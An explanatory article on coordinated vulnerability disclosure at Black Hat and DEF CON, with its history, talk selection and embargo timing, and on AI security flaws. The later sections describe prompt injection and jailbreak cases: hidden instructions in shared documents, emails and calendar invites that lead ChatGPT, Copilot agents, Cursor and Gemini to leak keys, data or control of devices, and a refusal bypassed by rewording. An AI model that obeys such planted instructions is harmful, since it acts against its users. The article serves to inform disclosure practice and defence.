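# Disclosing AI Security Flaws at Black Hat and DEF CON, and the Disclosure Norms for Language Models

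## What are Black Hat, DEF CON and coordinated disclosure?

Black Hat and DEF CON are computer security conferences held in Las Vegas during the same week every August. Researchers use them to show how they broke into operating systems, satellites, cash machines and, in recent years, language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Usually the researcher has already reported the weakness privately to the product's maker and given the maker time to fix it before speaking in public. The security industry calls this practice coordinated vulnerability disclosure.

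Security professionals distinguish between several things that most people call bugs. A vulnerability is a weakness in a system that an attacker can use to break its security. An exploit is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability. The broader term "flaw" covers any condition or behaviour that violates a system's safety or security policy, whether or not an attacker is involved. A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice to an honest user has a flaw, but vendors and researchers still dispute whether it also has a vulnerability.

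### Two conferences with one founder

DEF CON began before Black Hat, more or less by accident. In 1993 Jeff Moss, a young hacker who ran online bulletin boards, organised a farewell party in Las Vegas for a friend. The friend never turned up, but about 100 other people did, according to The Record's *Jeff Moss on DEF CON and its shadow power*. Moss had faxed an invitation to the local Secret Service office, and at least one agent came. By 2025 the event drew about 30,000 people.

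Black Hat followed in July 1997. *DEF CON and Black Hat and BSides, Oh My* says that many DEF CON regulars had security jobs by then, but their bosses would not pay for the trip. Moss wanted "a professional venue", as he later told eWeek in *Black Hat, DEF CON Founder Offers Insight Into Security Shows, Trends* (2015). The Black Hat web page for that first edition still has "DEF CON Communications Presents" across the top. In 2005 Moss sold Black Hat to the publisher CMP Media for a reported $13.9 million and kept DEF CON. The events company Informa now owns Black Hat and runs editions in several other countries. The Black Hat calendar for December 2026 lists one in Riyadh and one in London.

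Black Hat costs far more than DEF CON. A Briefings pass, which covers the two days of research talks, cost $2,799 in 2026, according to *Your Complete Guide to Black Hat USA 2026, Las Vegas* (Stephenson, 2026), a guide from the password-manager company LastPass. Black Hat's *Registration* page for 2025 lists similar prices, $2,699 for early buyers and $2,899 later, and offers a template letter for convincing a manager that the trip is worth the money. In *DEF CON 34 Early Bird Pricing Ends*, the forum moderator sleestak (2026) announced a price of $520 in cash at the door, or $560 to $600 online. Black Hat asks for government photo ID at the badge desk, but DEF CON promises always to take cash at the door and lets anyone redeem a ticket, so people can attend without telling the organisers who they are.

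Black Hat (2025) counted 20,000 attendees and more than 100 Briefings in Las Vegas that year. Attendees include heads of corporate security, researchers, academics, federal employees and cryptographers, according to *Best of Black Hat* (Sheridan, 2017), which marked the conference's twentieth anniversary. The conference also has paid training courses, demonstrations of open-source tools (89 in 2026, by its own count) and a large trade hall. Talks on how to attack AI agents take place a short walk from this hall, which a guest columnist in SiliconANGLE's *Finding big money for AI and a smaller world for security* (2026) described that August as a bandwagon of "million-dollar booths" for start-ups selling security for such agents.

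DEF CON also has vendors, but its culture is different. At the 2026 event, the digital-rights group EFF had a charity poker tournament, two contests and a T-shirt with a puzzle in its design. Attendees have long tampered with the hotel lifts. Moss told The Record that Black Hat is there to "help get me a better job" and DEF CON is there to "keep DEF CON weird". Many people attend both, and Black Hat pass holders can buy a DEF CON ticket in advance.

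### From discovery to the stage

Coordinated disclosure begins when a researcher finds a weakness and confirms it, typically by writing a proof of concept, a small exploit that shows the problem is real without doing damage.

The researcher then reports the flaw privately to the vendor, the company or project responsible for the product. Some vendors run a vulnerability disclosure programme, an official channel that accepts reports without promising payment. Others run a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for valid reports. Either may come with a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers or penalise their accounts if they follow the stated rules.

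Reporting a flaw to one vendor is often not enough. In October 2026, news broke of a 16-year-old vulnerability in EDK II, open-source code that nearly every maker of PC firmware, including Microsoft, builds on. Firmware is the software that starts a computer before its operating system loads. A fix to shared code like this protects people only after each company has built it into its own product and shipped it. In such cases, third parties called coordinators can pass the report to all affected vendors and arrange publication. The best known is CERT/CC, at Carnegie Mellon University.

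The next step is triage, in which the vendor's staff try to reproduce the problem, decide whether it is real and judge how urgent it is. Many score it on CVSS, a standard scale from 0 to 10 for the severity of software vulnerabilities; the EDK II bug got 9.5. Triage takes skill, and at popular projects it is the bottleneck. It's FOSS's *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences* explains that the maintainers of Linux, the operating-system core that runs most servers, now want newcomers to send one report and hold back any others until someone confirms that the first is in good shape. The maintainers will probably drop a report if the reporter leaves their questions unanswered for seven days.

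An embargo is an agreed period in which everyone who knows about a flaw keeps it secret while the vendor writes and tests a fix. Many researchers set a limit in advance, most often 90 days, so that the vendor cannot delay indefinitely. Companies further down the supply chain may learn of the flaw early so that they can prepare their own patches. The Traffic Light Protocol provides shared labels for who may receive the information. Red means named recipients only, amber means an organisation and those of its clients who need to know, green means a trusted community, and clear means anyone.

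None of this has legal force. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) says it works because everyone involved agrees to make it work. In October 2026 it failed at least twice in one week. Details of a bug nicknamed php2shell reached the discussion site Hacker News a day early, and someone sent a batch of Linux bugs to the public mailing list instead of the private one. The internet-infrastructure company Akamai complained that researchers and vendors then raced one another to reproduce php2shell and publish, and that attempts to exploit it began before most administrators knew there was anything to patch. A week later it was still unclear how much harm the bug could do, since nobody had demonstrated a complete attack.

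During disclosure, often before the fix is ready, the vendor or coordinator reserves a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier. This public label combines the year and a serial number, and refers to one vulnerability in a shared international catalogue. Without it, a hospital, its software supplier and its virus scanner may each use a different name for the same flaw without anyone noticing.

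On the agreed day, the vendor releases the fix with an advisory, a notice to users that lists the affected versions, how serious the problem is and what to install. The advisory normally credits the researcher who found the flaw. The researcher is then free to explain the flaw in full, and a talk at Black Hat or DEF CON in Las Vegas is one of the more prestigious ways to do so. The conference date often shapes the timetable from the start, because both the researcher and the vendor want to be finished by then.

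### Full disclosure and secrecy

Some people reject this sequence in favor of full disclosure, which means publishing the details of a vulnerability as early as possible, whether or not a fix exists. Its advocates argue that users can't protect themselves from a vulnerability they haven't heard of or demand that it be fixed, and that a vendor has little reason to spend money on a problem its customers don't know about. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier called full disclosure "a damned good idea" in 2007, arguing that only public scrutiny reliably improves security. Supporters of coordinated disclosure reply that publishing the details before a patch is available greatly helps low-skilled attackers, while most users can't act on the information.

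Much of this disagreement depends on how likely it is that somebody else already knows about the flaw. Researchers call the independent finding of the same vulnerability rediscovery. Keeping a flaw secret during the repair does little harm if rediscovery is rare, but if it is common, an embargo mainly withholds information from defenders. The Linux maintainers treat bugs found with AI help as public from the outset because several people tend to find them within a day.

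On 27 June 2026, a researcher using the name "bikini" began posting exploits for unpatched open-source programs on the code-sharing site GitHub without warning the maintainers. The collection grew to more than 30, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researcher Explains Release of Undisclosed Zero-Day Exploits*. The researcher had used OpenAI's models to automate the search and told the magazine that live exploits draw newcomers into the field better than write-ups of old bugs. Clubic's *130 exploits 0-day d'un coup, accessibles sur GitHub* puts the number claimed at over 130 but reports that outsiders who reviewed the files found only about fifteen distinct targets, with many false alarms among the rest.

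At least one entry was a serious vulnerability, rated 9.2 on the CVSS scale, in libssh2, a component of many common tools. Attackers soon began exploiting it. The case is weaker evidence against full disclosure than it may seem, because another researcher, Tristan Madani, had already found the bug and reported it to the security company VulnCheck, which published it through the formal channels. The attackers could have learned of it from either disclosure. But "bikini" added a ready-made exploit when libssh2 had no stable release containing the fix.

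The remaining option is to tell nobody. Criminals and spies keep vulnerabilities secret to use them, and brokers keep them secret to sell them. Researchers sometimes stay silent for other reasons, such as a confidentiality agreement. Advocates of coordinated disclosure and of full disclosure both say they want vulnerabilities fixed, but they disagree about how to achieve that. Secrecy leaves a vulnerability open to whoever finds it next.

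### How the norm arose

Coordinated disclosure is a compromise that followed a long dispute over how to handle security flaws. In November 1988 a self-copying program written by Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, spread across the early internet and severely slowed thousands of machines. The people trying to stop it had no common place to report what they found. Within weeks the US defence research agency DARPA had funded a team at Carnegie Mellon to collect such reports. The team, which became CERT/CC, took reports in confidence, passed them to vendors and generally published an advisory only once a fix was available.

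But vendors could take as long as they liked to fix flaws. In November 1993, largely out of frustration with CERT, Scott Chasin started Bugtraq, a mailing list where anyone could publish a vulnerability regardless of what the vendor thought. Elias Levy, who moderated the list from 1996 to 2001, recalled that vendors at the time "weren't making any patches". The list grew from 2,500 subscribers in May 1995 to more than 40,000 by February 2000. *The Future of Vulnerability Disclosure?* (Rauch, 1999) described new flaws as a daily event that came with the growing complexity of software. Rauch had helped found SecurityFocus, which took over Bugtraq that year.

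Some vendors objected to full disclosure, and in 2001 Scott Culp, a security manager at Microsoft, called it "information anarchy". The alternative was known as "responsible disclosure" until Microsoft proposed the more neutral "coordinated disclosure", which does not imply that people who disclose differently are irresponsible. Meanwhile, some supporters of full disclosure thought Bugtraq had become less committed to it. In July 2002, the same summer that the security company Symantec bought SecurityFocus, Len Rose and John Cartwright set up a rival list called Full Disclosure. LWN's *Full Disclosure back in full* reported that the list shut down abruptly in March 2014 and returned a week later under new management. Its present home page, Nmap's *Fulldisclosure*, credits the movement with forcing vendors to admit and repair flaws they would rather have hidden. This is the movement's own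 account, though Levy's recollection of the early 1990s partly supports it.

The quarrel reached Black Hat in July 2005. Michael Lynn, a researcher at the Atlanta firm Internet Security Systems (ISS), was due to speak about a vulnerability in the routers of Cisco, whose equipment carried much of the internet's traffic. ISS had approved the talk but forbade it two days beforehand. The night before the conference opened, someone tore about 30 pages out of the printed proceedings by hand at Cisco's request. Attendees found a photocopied apology from Black Hat in their place. Cisco and ISS offered to give a joint presentation instead, but Black Hat declined because the slot was Lynn's.

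Lynn went on stage with a substitute talk about internet telephony, dropped it after a few minutes and began explaining the router vulnerability, saying he would rather resign than keep it private. Cisco and ISS sued both Lynn and Black Hat that same day. ISS claimed copyright in the slides, and Cisco claimed copyright in the decompiled router code they showed, as well as trade secrets. The parties settled almost at once. Lynn had to hand over a copy of his research data for forensic analysis, erase his own and never discuss the vulnerability again. FBI agents asked questions at the conference, but no arrest warrant followed.

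Cisco already knew about the problem, since ISS said the two companies had been working on it in the background. The dispute was over who decides when research is ready for the public. Cisco maintained that Lynn had disclosed only new ways to exploit old vulnerabilities, not a new vulnerability. The attempt to keep the subject quiet failed, and attendees printed T-shirts about the affair.

Relations later improved. More vendors opened reporting channels and began paying for reports, and the old lists lost their purpose. Bugtraq changed owners several times and went silent in early 2021. The security researcher Jonathan Brossard announced its return at DEF CON on 7 August 2026. The August instalment of Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) quotes him promising "full disclosure, researcher-first, no corporate filter". According to Bugtraq's announcement (2026), there are now two lists,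 the original and one for AI research and formal proofs. Moss welcomed the relaunch, saying "I believe the bug belongs to the finder". Security.NL's *33 jaar oude Bugtraq-mailinglist kondigt nieuwe start aan* reports doubts on Hacker News that anyone needs it, since researchers have plenty of places to publish and hardly use the mailing lists that survived.

### Language models and two ways to attack them

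These habits all formed around software that people write line by line, whereas developers train a language model. They first train it on a huge amount of text to predict what comes next, then train it further to answer questions, follow instructions and refuse certain requests, such as help with making a weapon. Many developers also add separate filters that check the model's inputs and outputs. An agent is a language model connected to tools that let it act as well as answer, so it can do things like browse the web, read a mailbox, run code or place an order.

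A language model receives the developer's rules, the user's question and any web page or e-mail the user wants processed as one stream of text. Well-built ordinary software keeps commands separate from data, but a language model relies only on learned tendencies to tell instructions it should obey from text it should merely process. An attacker can exploit those tendencies with words alone.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to produce what its safeguards should block. Suppose a school gives its pupils a maths tutor built on a language model and instructs it to offer hints but never answers. A pupil asks for a story that includes the answers, and the tutor writes it. This spoils only one homework exercise, but developers worry about jailbreaks that extract material about weapons or computer intrusion. The most valuable kind is the universal jailbreak, which works across a wide range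 of forbidden requests.

In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that a model reads, and the model follows them against its user's interest. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to summarise a recipe from a website. The site's owner has added an instruction, invisible to human visitors, for any AI to mention penguins, and the summary mentions them. The user did nothing wrong and may not know why the penguins are there. In a jailbreak, by contrast, the user tries to make the model break the developer's rules.

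The same kind of hidden line is more serious with an agent, because an attacker could use it to tell the agent to forward the user's mail or hand over a password. According to Stephenson's list, the 2026 Black Hat programme had one Briefing on attacks against AI browsers and another on turning agents into tools for stealing credentials.

Schneier (2025), in *August 2025 Archives*, titled a note on one such attack "We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs" (an LLM is a large language model). A vendor that receives a report of a prompt injection can usually block that particular route by retraining the model, adding a filter or removing a tool from the agent. The underlying weakness remains, and another researcher may find a different route to the same result. This makes coordinated disclosure difficult, because the embargo is supposed to end when the fix is ready.

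## How does AI security research get onto the stage?

Conference organisers choose talks months in advance, so a researcher often has to describe a flaw to reviewers while the vendor is still working on the fix. Black Hat and DEF CON each have a board of security practitioners that chooses the main-stage speakers. DEF CON also lets smaller groups choose the speakers for a large part of its programme.

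### How Black Hat chooses its Briefings

Black Hat issues a separate call for submissions to each event. The call for Las Vegas in 2026 closed on 20 March, four and a half months before the talks, according to *Blackhat and Human Factors*, a Shostack + Friends Blog post by the board member who runs the human factors track. The London call ran from 3 June to 22 July, with decisions by 25 September and the talks on 9 and 10 December.

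Black Hat received thousands of submissions in 2026, its president Suzy Pallett said in SiliconANGLE's *How peer review keeps Black Hat’s global stage credible* (2026). In 2018 it received about 1,000. If all the 2026 submissions were for Las Vegas, at most about 6 per cent were accepted. Pallett also said that the review board is separate from the event's organisers and that nothing reaches the stage without its approval. SiliconANGLE was a paid media partner of the event. Companies can still buy speaking time, and Black Hat advertised more than 120 sponsored sessions in Las Vegas, about as many as there were Briefings.

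In *New Year wish list of an Infosec Conference Content Reviewer*, Price (2017) estimated that reviewers spend only five to ten minutes on each of 100 to 200 submissions per event. Price sat on the review board then and is now Black Hat's chief operating officer.

Because the reading is so short, the submission form matters a lot. Black Hat (2026) lists all the form's fields in a preparation document for the London event. Submitters write an abstract of 75 to 300 words, a detailed outline, three takeaways for the audience and an explanation of what is new in the work. At most two people may speak, and they must send a video so that the board can judge how they present. Submitters may use a language model to polish their text or look for earlier work, but not to write any of the text.

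On Black Hat's submission form, anyone whose talk reveals a new vulnerability has to describe it, including technical details, the affected systems and the possible impact. They also state whether they have disclosed it and, if so, list the vendors they told, the dates, the current status and whether a patch exists. Black Hat says it "strongly supports coordinated disclosure", but the form doesn't make telling the vendor a condition of acceptance. The review board may learn the details of an unpatched vulnerability months before the public does.

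Other questions on the form affect when the research comes out. Submitters must list everywhere else they plan to publish, including blogs and social media, and say how much they will reveal there. If they have shown any of the work before, they estimate what percentage is new. They also choose whether Black Hat may publish the title and abstract as soon as it accepts the talk. If no fix exists yet, attackers can learn where to look from a title that names the product.

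AI proposals have often failed for more ordinary reasons. *Black Hat AI Track Submissions* (Hamiel, 2023) described the surge in submissions that followed the first excitement over language models. Many submitters wrote that they had used "AI" for some task without naming the method, and many never measured whether it worked. Hamiel, who reviewed for the AI track, wanted talks that attendees could use immediately, with enough detail to reproduce the work. Hamiel advised submitters who could not share that much for confidentiality reasons to reconsider, because the result would look like a sales pitch. Sharing that much detail about an attack is safer once a fix is out.

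### DEF CON's main stage and its villages

DEF CON's main stage has its own call for papers and review board. Highwiz (2018) gave an unusually frank account of the board in *A Look Into the DEF CON CFP Review Board*. That year it had 16 general reviewers, six specialists and two staff members. Reviewers could see one another's votes and, unless the submitter had asked to stay anonymous, the submitter's name. They argued openly about proposals, sometimes heatedly, and one of them might search earlier talks and disclosures to check how new the work was. A general reviewer spent roughly 280 unpaid hours on this. Reviewers often commented, "This is not a DEF CON talk," and the board turned down some good proposals because they suited a developer conference or Black Hat better.

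Another reviewer's statistics show that the board accepted 107 of 551 submissions, about one in five (jericho.blog, 2018). Submitters had also sent 216 of them to Black Hat, and 51 would speak at DEF CON only if Black Hat accepted them too. Submitters promised to release an exploit in 77 cases, up from 56 the year before. Only 11 submissions were about AI or machine learning, and some of those submitters "didn't quite seem to know what those terms really mean".

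The two programmes still overlap. In August 2026, Simcha Kosman of Palo Alto Networks had a Wednesday slot at Black Hat for research on ChatGPT's sandbox, the sealed-off environment where the chatbot runs code, and a Sunday slot at DEF CON.

Much of DEF CON takes place in its villages, which are volunteer-run areas each devoted to a single subject, such as lock-picking or AI. In early 2026, sleestak's *DEF CON 34 Calls for Content are OPEN!* invited applications from villages, communities, contests, parties and musicians before the call for main-stage talks had opened. Groups that are accepted then recruit their own speakers. AppSec Village's *Call for Proposals* (2026) ran from 1 April to 31 May. Adversary Village's *Call for Papers* (2026) also closed on 31 May and offered half-hour talks on one of DEF CON's shared stages.

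Each group writes its own rules, so disclosure requirements differ. MEACS, a community at the 2026 event, lists responsible disclosure among the selection criteria in its *Call for Speakers*. It also bars material under an embargo that the speaker cannot clear before the conference, which is stricter than anything on Black Hat's form.

### A flaw found in March

An invented example shows how these dates interact with an embargo. On Monday 9 March 2026, a researcher finds that a hidden instruction can make a company's AI agent hand over its user's files, and needs three days to confirm it. Black Hat's deadline is the following week, and the researcher intends to give the vendor the usual 90 days. The table compares reporting the flaw at once with delaying the report so that the 90 days end on the day of the talk.

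| Date in 2026 | Researcher reports at once | Researcher waits |
|---|---|---|
| 12 March | Tells the vendor; the 90 days begin | Tells nobody |
| 20 March | Submits the talk and lists the vendor as notified | Submits the talk and admits that the vendor does not know |
| 7 May | Day 56 of the embargo | Tells the vendor; the 90 days begin |
| 2 June | Black Hat announces its programme on day 82 | Black Hat announces its programme on day 26 |
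| 10 June | The embargo ends | Day 34 of the embargo |
| 5 August | Gives the talk, eight weeks after the embargo ended | Gives the talk on the day the embargo ends |

Reporting at once is better for users, who could have a fix eight weeks before the talk. But if the vendor publishes a full advisory in June, or someone else works out the details from the patch, the audience in August will already know about the flaw. The researcher therefore has a reason to keep quiet after 10 June and to hope the vendor does too.

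Waiting avoids this problem, but it leaves users exposed for eight more weeks to anyone else who finds the flaw. Black Hat's question about vendor notification discourages waiting a little, because the researcher has to admit to the board that the vendor hasn't been told. How often people wait is hard to tell, since usually only the researcher knows when they found the flaw.

The date of the talk also puts pressure on the vendor. If a vendor is told of a flaw in March and needs more than 90 days to fix it, it can ask for an extension to 5 August, and the researcher loses nothing by agreeing. Any delay beyond that would mean giving up the talk. The vendor therefore has to ship something by early August, and with an AI agent the quickest option may be to block only the route the researcher plans to show. Attackers may also learn from a programme announced in June that the agent has a flaw,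 before there is any fix.

A researcher who finds a flaw late may not be able to wait 90 days before presenting it. A flaw reported on 31 May, the day the two village calls closed, would reach day 90 on 29 August, almost three weeks after DEF CON ended. The researcher would then have to persuade the vendor to hurry, leave out the details or give up the slot.

### How much of the programme is about AI?

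Rousseau (2026), in *AI Agents Take Center Stage at Black Hat USA 2026*, counted 35 talks on AI among 121 Briefings, or 29 per cent. Rousseau works for Straiker, which sells AI security. The total is consistent with Black Hat's announcement of "over 100" Briefings, but the announcement doesn't break them down by topic, so it can't be used to check the count of 35.

The count is rough. Rousseau names 29 of the talks and mentions several government and industry panels without listing them. Some descriptions are garbled, including one that says a speaker "Earned $supported bounties". The list also leaves out OpenAI's talk about its own agents, which the research firm Forrester considered the most discussed session of the week.

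It also combines several kinds of talk. Going by Rousseau's headings, 12 of the 29 named talks are about attacking AI agents or the infrastructure that AI runs on. Nine use language models for jobs such as finding vulnerabilities in ordinary software, six are about defence and two are about policy. A researcher would normally report the attacks in the first group to whoever builds or runs the AI, and talks in that group made up about a tenth of the Briefings.

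Even a tenth is a big increase from DEF CON in 2018, when AI and machine learning together made up 2 per cent of submissions. The comparison is loose, because the tenth refers to accepted talks and the 2 per cent to proposals at a different conference. Forrester (2025) called AI the "Belle Of The Ball (Again)" at Black Hat in 2025. In 2026 it was hard to overhear a conversation about anything else, according to *How AI anxieties dominated the summer's big cybersecurity conference* (Geller, 2026).

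Forrester's *Harness Up For Our Black Hat 2026 Recap* (2026) reported that industrial systems, connected devices, browsers and mobile phones got far less attention than agents did. Forrester thought this was a mistake, because agents act through those same systems and, if the systems are insecure, can do damage without escaping from anything. It also noted that the people who supervise and approve what agents do hardly came up. Forrester has a stake in the subject too, since two of its analysts gave a Briefing on how to monitor what agents are trying to do.

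### Speakers with something to sell

Most of the people who attack AI agents on stage work for security companies. At least seven of the ten such talks that Rousseau lists had speakers from firms that sell security products: two each from Check Point and Zenity, and one each from Novee Security, Rein Security and Rubrik. Zenity, which sells protection for AI agents, was also one of Black Hat's commercial partners that year, and its staff had two more sessions at DEF CON the same week. There is no sign that the partnership influenced the review board's decision to accept Zenity's talks.

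A conference slot is good publicity. Synack (2026), which sells penetration testing, issued a press release with the times and rooms of its employees' talks at both conferences. One was a DEF CON panel on bug reports written with AI help, where Synack joined four companies that run bug bounty platforms. All five companies have a commercial interest in how the industry handles such reports.

The organisers try to keep out advertising. Black Hat asks speakers on its form whether their employer sells anything related to the topic and, if so, how they will stay neutral. SecTor, Black Hat's conference in Toronto, treats it as a warning sign if a company owns the material and hired the presenter to promote its business. MEACS bans vendor pitches.

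These rules can stop a speaker from giving a sales pitch, but they have less effect on how a company picks its targets, how alarming it makes the result sound or what remedy it recommends. Announcing a new class of vulnerability gets more attention than announcing another example of a known one. The 2026 programmes had a talk on AI browsers subtitled "A New Vulnerability Class", and Rousseau's list credits another speaker with a new class called "Remote Prompt Execution". Some of these labels may turn out to be useful, but the companies that coin them benefit even if they don't.

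An audience can trust a security company's demonstration of an attack more than its estimate of how many customers are at risk, because the vendor can check whether the attack works, which makes it harder to exaggerate. The trade hall gives some idea of what sells. Schneier on Security's *Black Hat State of Security Vendors* (2026) carried a complaint that tools which only tell buyers how bad things are seem "frustratingly plentiful" compared with tools that fix anything.

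The companies that build the models have their own interests. Two of the four members of DEF CON's 2026 keynote panel on rules for defenders and attackers worked for Google, and one worked for Anthropic. One of the Google employees also co-chairs the AI Village, which listed the panel in its programme. Reviewers can also be speakers. Adam Shostack, whose blog carried the invitation to Black Hat's human factors track, had a Briefing that year on anticipating threats to language-model products.

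### Public tests of language models at DEF CON

DEF CON has also let visitors attack language models at the conference. The security industry calls this red teaming, which means playing the attacker to find weaknesses before a real attacker does.

In August 2023 the AI Village and two non-profits, Humane Intelligence and SeedAI, held the first Generative Red Team, with support from the White House. Participants had 50 minutes at a laptop to make language models from eight companies misbehave, for example by giving away a hidden credit card number. The organisers counted 2,244 participants and more than 17,000 conversations. But participants did not know whose model they were attacking, and the full results came out only in 2024, so the public had little chance to track whether a particular flaw was fixed. Sorelle Friedler and colleagues argued in 2023 that red teaming could not be a "one-stop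 solution" to the harms of AI and had to be combined with other checks, such as outside audits.

The second event, in August 2024, was smaller and closer to a real disclosure process. Its only target was OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, paired with WildGuard, a separate filter meant to catch harmful requests and answers. Over two days, 495 participants filed 200 flaw reports and won $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, *To Err is AI*, 2024).

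The organisers wanted to find out whether vulnerability reporting practices would also work for harms that need no attacker, such as a lawyer filing a brief with court cases that a chatbot invented. They defined a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated intent and scope. To give participants a stated intent to test against, they wrote a new model card, a public document describing what a model is for and how well it performs. They deliberately made the card's claims too ambitious to be true, and participants had to disprove them.

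A panel from the Allen Institute and its safety partner, the UL Research Institutes, judged the reports. Each report had to give evidence of an important problem that contradicted the model card. The system logged every prompt and answer so that participants could not hide the times the model behaved well.

The panel sent most reports back at the first stage of review. DEF CON's hackers were used to proving a vulnerability with one working example, and many submitted a single jailbreak. The panel considered this weak evidence about a system whose answers vary by chance, and wanted proof that the model failed systematically. To keep people from giving up, the panel introduced a $50 prize for an interesting single prompt alongside $500 for a systematic failure. Participants then found they could mass-produce jailbreaks and collect $50 for each, and by the end of the first day the panel had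 stopped paying the small prize for them.

One security engineer was annoyed first by the demand for more evidence and then by losing the $50 prize. After several talks with the panel, the engineer learned to demonstrate wider failures and won $2,350, including $1,000 for the best body of work. Another participant, a policy researcher, noticed that the card's broad claims seemed to cover legal advice. OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong or invented, so the panel changed the card to exclude that use.

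While reading the reports, the organisers also found a mistake in their own setup. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, the setup asked OLMo again with added instructions to refuse, instead of blocking the answer, which made jailbreaks easier. Participants could not see how the parts fitted together, and customers of commercial chatbots often cannot either, so a report about "the model" may be about a filter or a setting around it.

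McGregor and colleagues helped run the event, so their assessment is not independent. They admit that they prepared it in three months and ran it with four separate pieces of software, and say it would have failed without staff coaching participants in person. Few vendors could offer such coaching to everyone who sends them a report. The participants were also mostly hackers, who concentrated on getting past safeguards, so the event is weaker evidence of the flaws that ordinary users would report.

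The correction about legal advice is also limited, because it changed only the documentation. The paper argues that the correction makes the same harm much less likely among responsible users, but a lawyer who doesn't check whether a case exists probably hasn't read the model card.

By 2026 the Generative Red Team was no longer on the programme. AI Village offered 12 sessions on DEF CON's stages, six informal "fireside chats", 34 posters and two competitions. In 2023 people had attacked chatbots by typing at them, but in one of the 2026 competitions, HalCTF, entrants had to build agents to attack the targets for them. All the agents used the same central model service so that nobody could win by paying for more computing power.

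The posters were new to the village, which borrowed the format from research conferences. Authors stood beside their work for an hour and answered questions. Many posters described prompt injections delivered through channels such as phone calls, Slack messages and product descriptions. One covered lessons from a reward programme for AI vulnerabilities, and another, by Jessica Ji and Colin Shea-Blymyer, was about how to write better red-teaming reports.

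### Other places to present

Researchers who miss the Las Vegas deadlines, or who don't want to wait until August, can submit to other conferences, such as the local, volunteer-run BSides security events. One takes place in Las Vegas in the same week as Black Hat, and 73 of DEF CON's 551 submissions in 2018 had also been submitted there. BSides Vancouver (2026) took proposals until 1 March for an event that began on 31 May, and its reviewers scored them and invited the highest scorers first. The deadline was 91 days before the event, compared with 138 for Black Hat. If a researcher had reported a flaw on the day of the Vancouver deadline, a 90-day embargo would have ended the day before the conference began.

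Academic security conferences mostly select written papers, which have to set out their methods and compare the results with earlier work. They are better suited to research that security staff can't use straight away. Hamiel's example was attacks on image-recognition systems, which academics had studied at length and most companies had ignored. A researcher can sometimes present the same work at Black Hat and an academic conference, because academic committees often don't count a Black Hat talk as a publication, though Shostack's blog advises checking with the other venue and telling Black Hat. Some academic meetings also accept talks without a paper. In 2025, USENIX revived Enigma, its talk series on broad security and privacy questions, as part of its main security symposium. For 2026, it took proposals until 31 March and answered by 13 May.

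## What happened to the AI flaws shown at Black Hat?

By the time researchers showed AI flaws at Black Hat between 2024 and 2026, vendors had fixed most of them. When the flaw was in ordinary software around the model, the vendor could usually fix it like any other bug. But prompt injection kept coming back in new forms, against the same product or a similar one.

### Hidden instructions in Copilot and its rivals

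In August 2024 Michael Bargury, co-founder of Zenity, gave talks on attacking Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office programs. Zenity's researchers planted instructions in e-mails, Teams messages and calendar invitations that they expected Copilot to read. This let them hijack the assistant, according to SecurityWeek's *Major Enterprise AI Assistants Can Be Abused for Data Theft, Manipulation*, published a year later.

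At Black Hat on 6 August 2025, Bargury showed the last slide of the earlier talk again and asked whether anything had improved. SC Media's *Sloppy AI defenses take cybersecurity back to the 1990s, researchers say* (2025) quotes the answer, "they've changed — but they're not better." That answer suits Zenity, which sells protection for AI agents, but Bargury and a colleague, Tamir Ishay Sharbat, supported it with prompt injections against five products. Zenity called these attacks AgentFlayer.

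To attack a ChatGPT user, the attacker needed only the victim's e-mail address, which they used to share a document containing hidden instructions. When the victim asked ChatGPT to process the document, the chatbot searched the victim's Google Drive for API keys (passwords that programs use with one another) and sent them out. OpenAI confirmed a patch, according to JikGuard's *AI agents face prompt injection and persistence risks, researchers warn*.

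Companies use Microsoft's Copilot Studio to build their own agents, often for customer service. Zenity found more than 3,000 of these agents that interact with the open internet. Sharbat built a copy of one company's agent and got the copy to e-mail out the customer database without any employee doing anything. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, fixed it within two months and paid a bounty. Writing on the website of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, the finders concluded from their own tests that Microsoft had mainly added a filter to catch their malicious text.

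Bargury doubted that this solved the problem, since an attacker can word the same instruction differently. Rewording worked in Zenity's attack on Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Cursor refused to look for API keys, then found them when the researcher described them in other terms. Cursor's maker told Zenity that it knew about the issue, that connecting outside tools was inherently risky and that users should adjust their settings. Rebecca Lynch of Nvidia, who showed other attacks on Cursor at the same conference, said the company had responded to her report with optional safeguards.

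Zenity's other two targets were Google's Gemini and Salesforce's Einstein, both AI assistants. Salesforce's software stores companies' customer records, and the researchers showed that an attacker could use Einstein to redirect a company's correspondence with its customers. They also showed that an attacker could get Gemini to give a user the attacker's bank account number in place of a customer's. Zenity said that vendors had marked these reports "won't fix", but both companies told SecurityWeek otherwise. Salesforce said it had fixed "the specific issue" on 11 July, almost four weeks before the talk. Google said it had recently deployed layered defences against this type of attack, which it said criminals rarely use, but it gave no date.

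### A calendar invitation to Gemini

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) were the second team to present attacks on Google's AI that week. *Invitation Is All You Need!* demonstrates 14 attacks on Gemini assistants, using e-mails, shared documents and calendar invitations. In the invitation attack, Gemini reads hidden instructions when the victim asks what is on the calendar, and may then act on them. Working only on their own accounts, the researchers stole e-mails, deleted appointments, streamed video of the user and opened the windows of a connected home.

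The researchers reported the flaws to Google on 22 February 2025 through its bug bounty and also asked a few Google employees to pass the report to the right people. Google requested 90 days, which ran until 23 May, and met the researchers online on 6 March. On 26 June it sent them a statement for the paper, listing its new defences. Gemini would ask users to confirm more of its sensitive actions and handle web links more strictly. Classifiers, which are programs trained to sort text into categories, would look for injected instructions. Google called the techniques "theoretical" in the statement, although the researchers had sent it videos of all 14 attacks. Witts (2025), in *Google's Gemini AI Agent Tricked By Malicious Calendar Invites*, reported on the Black Hat talk on 7 August, eleven weeks after the 90 days ended.

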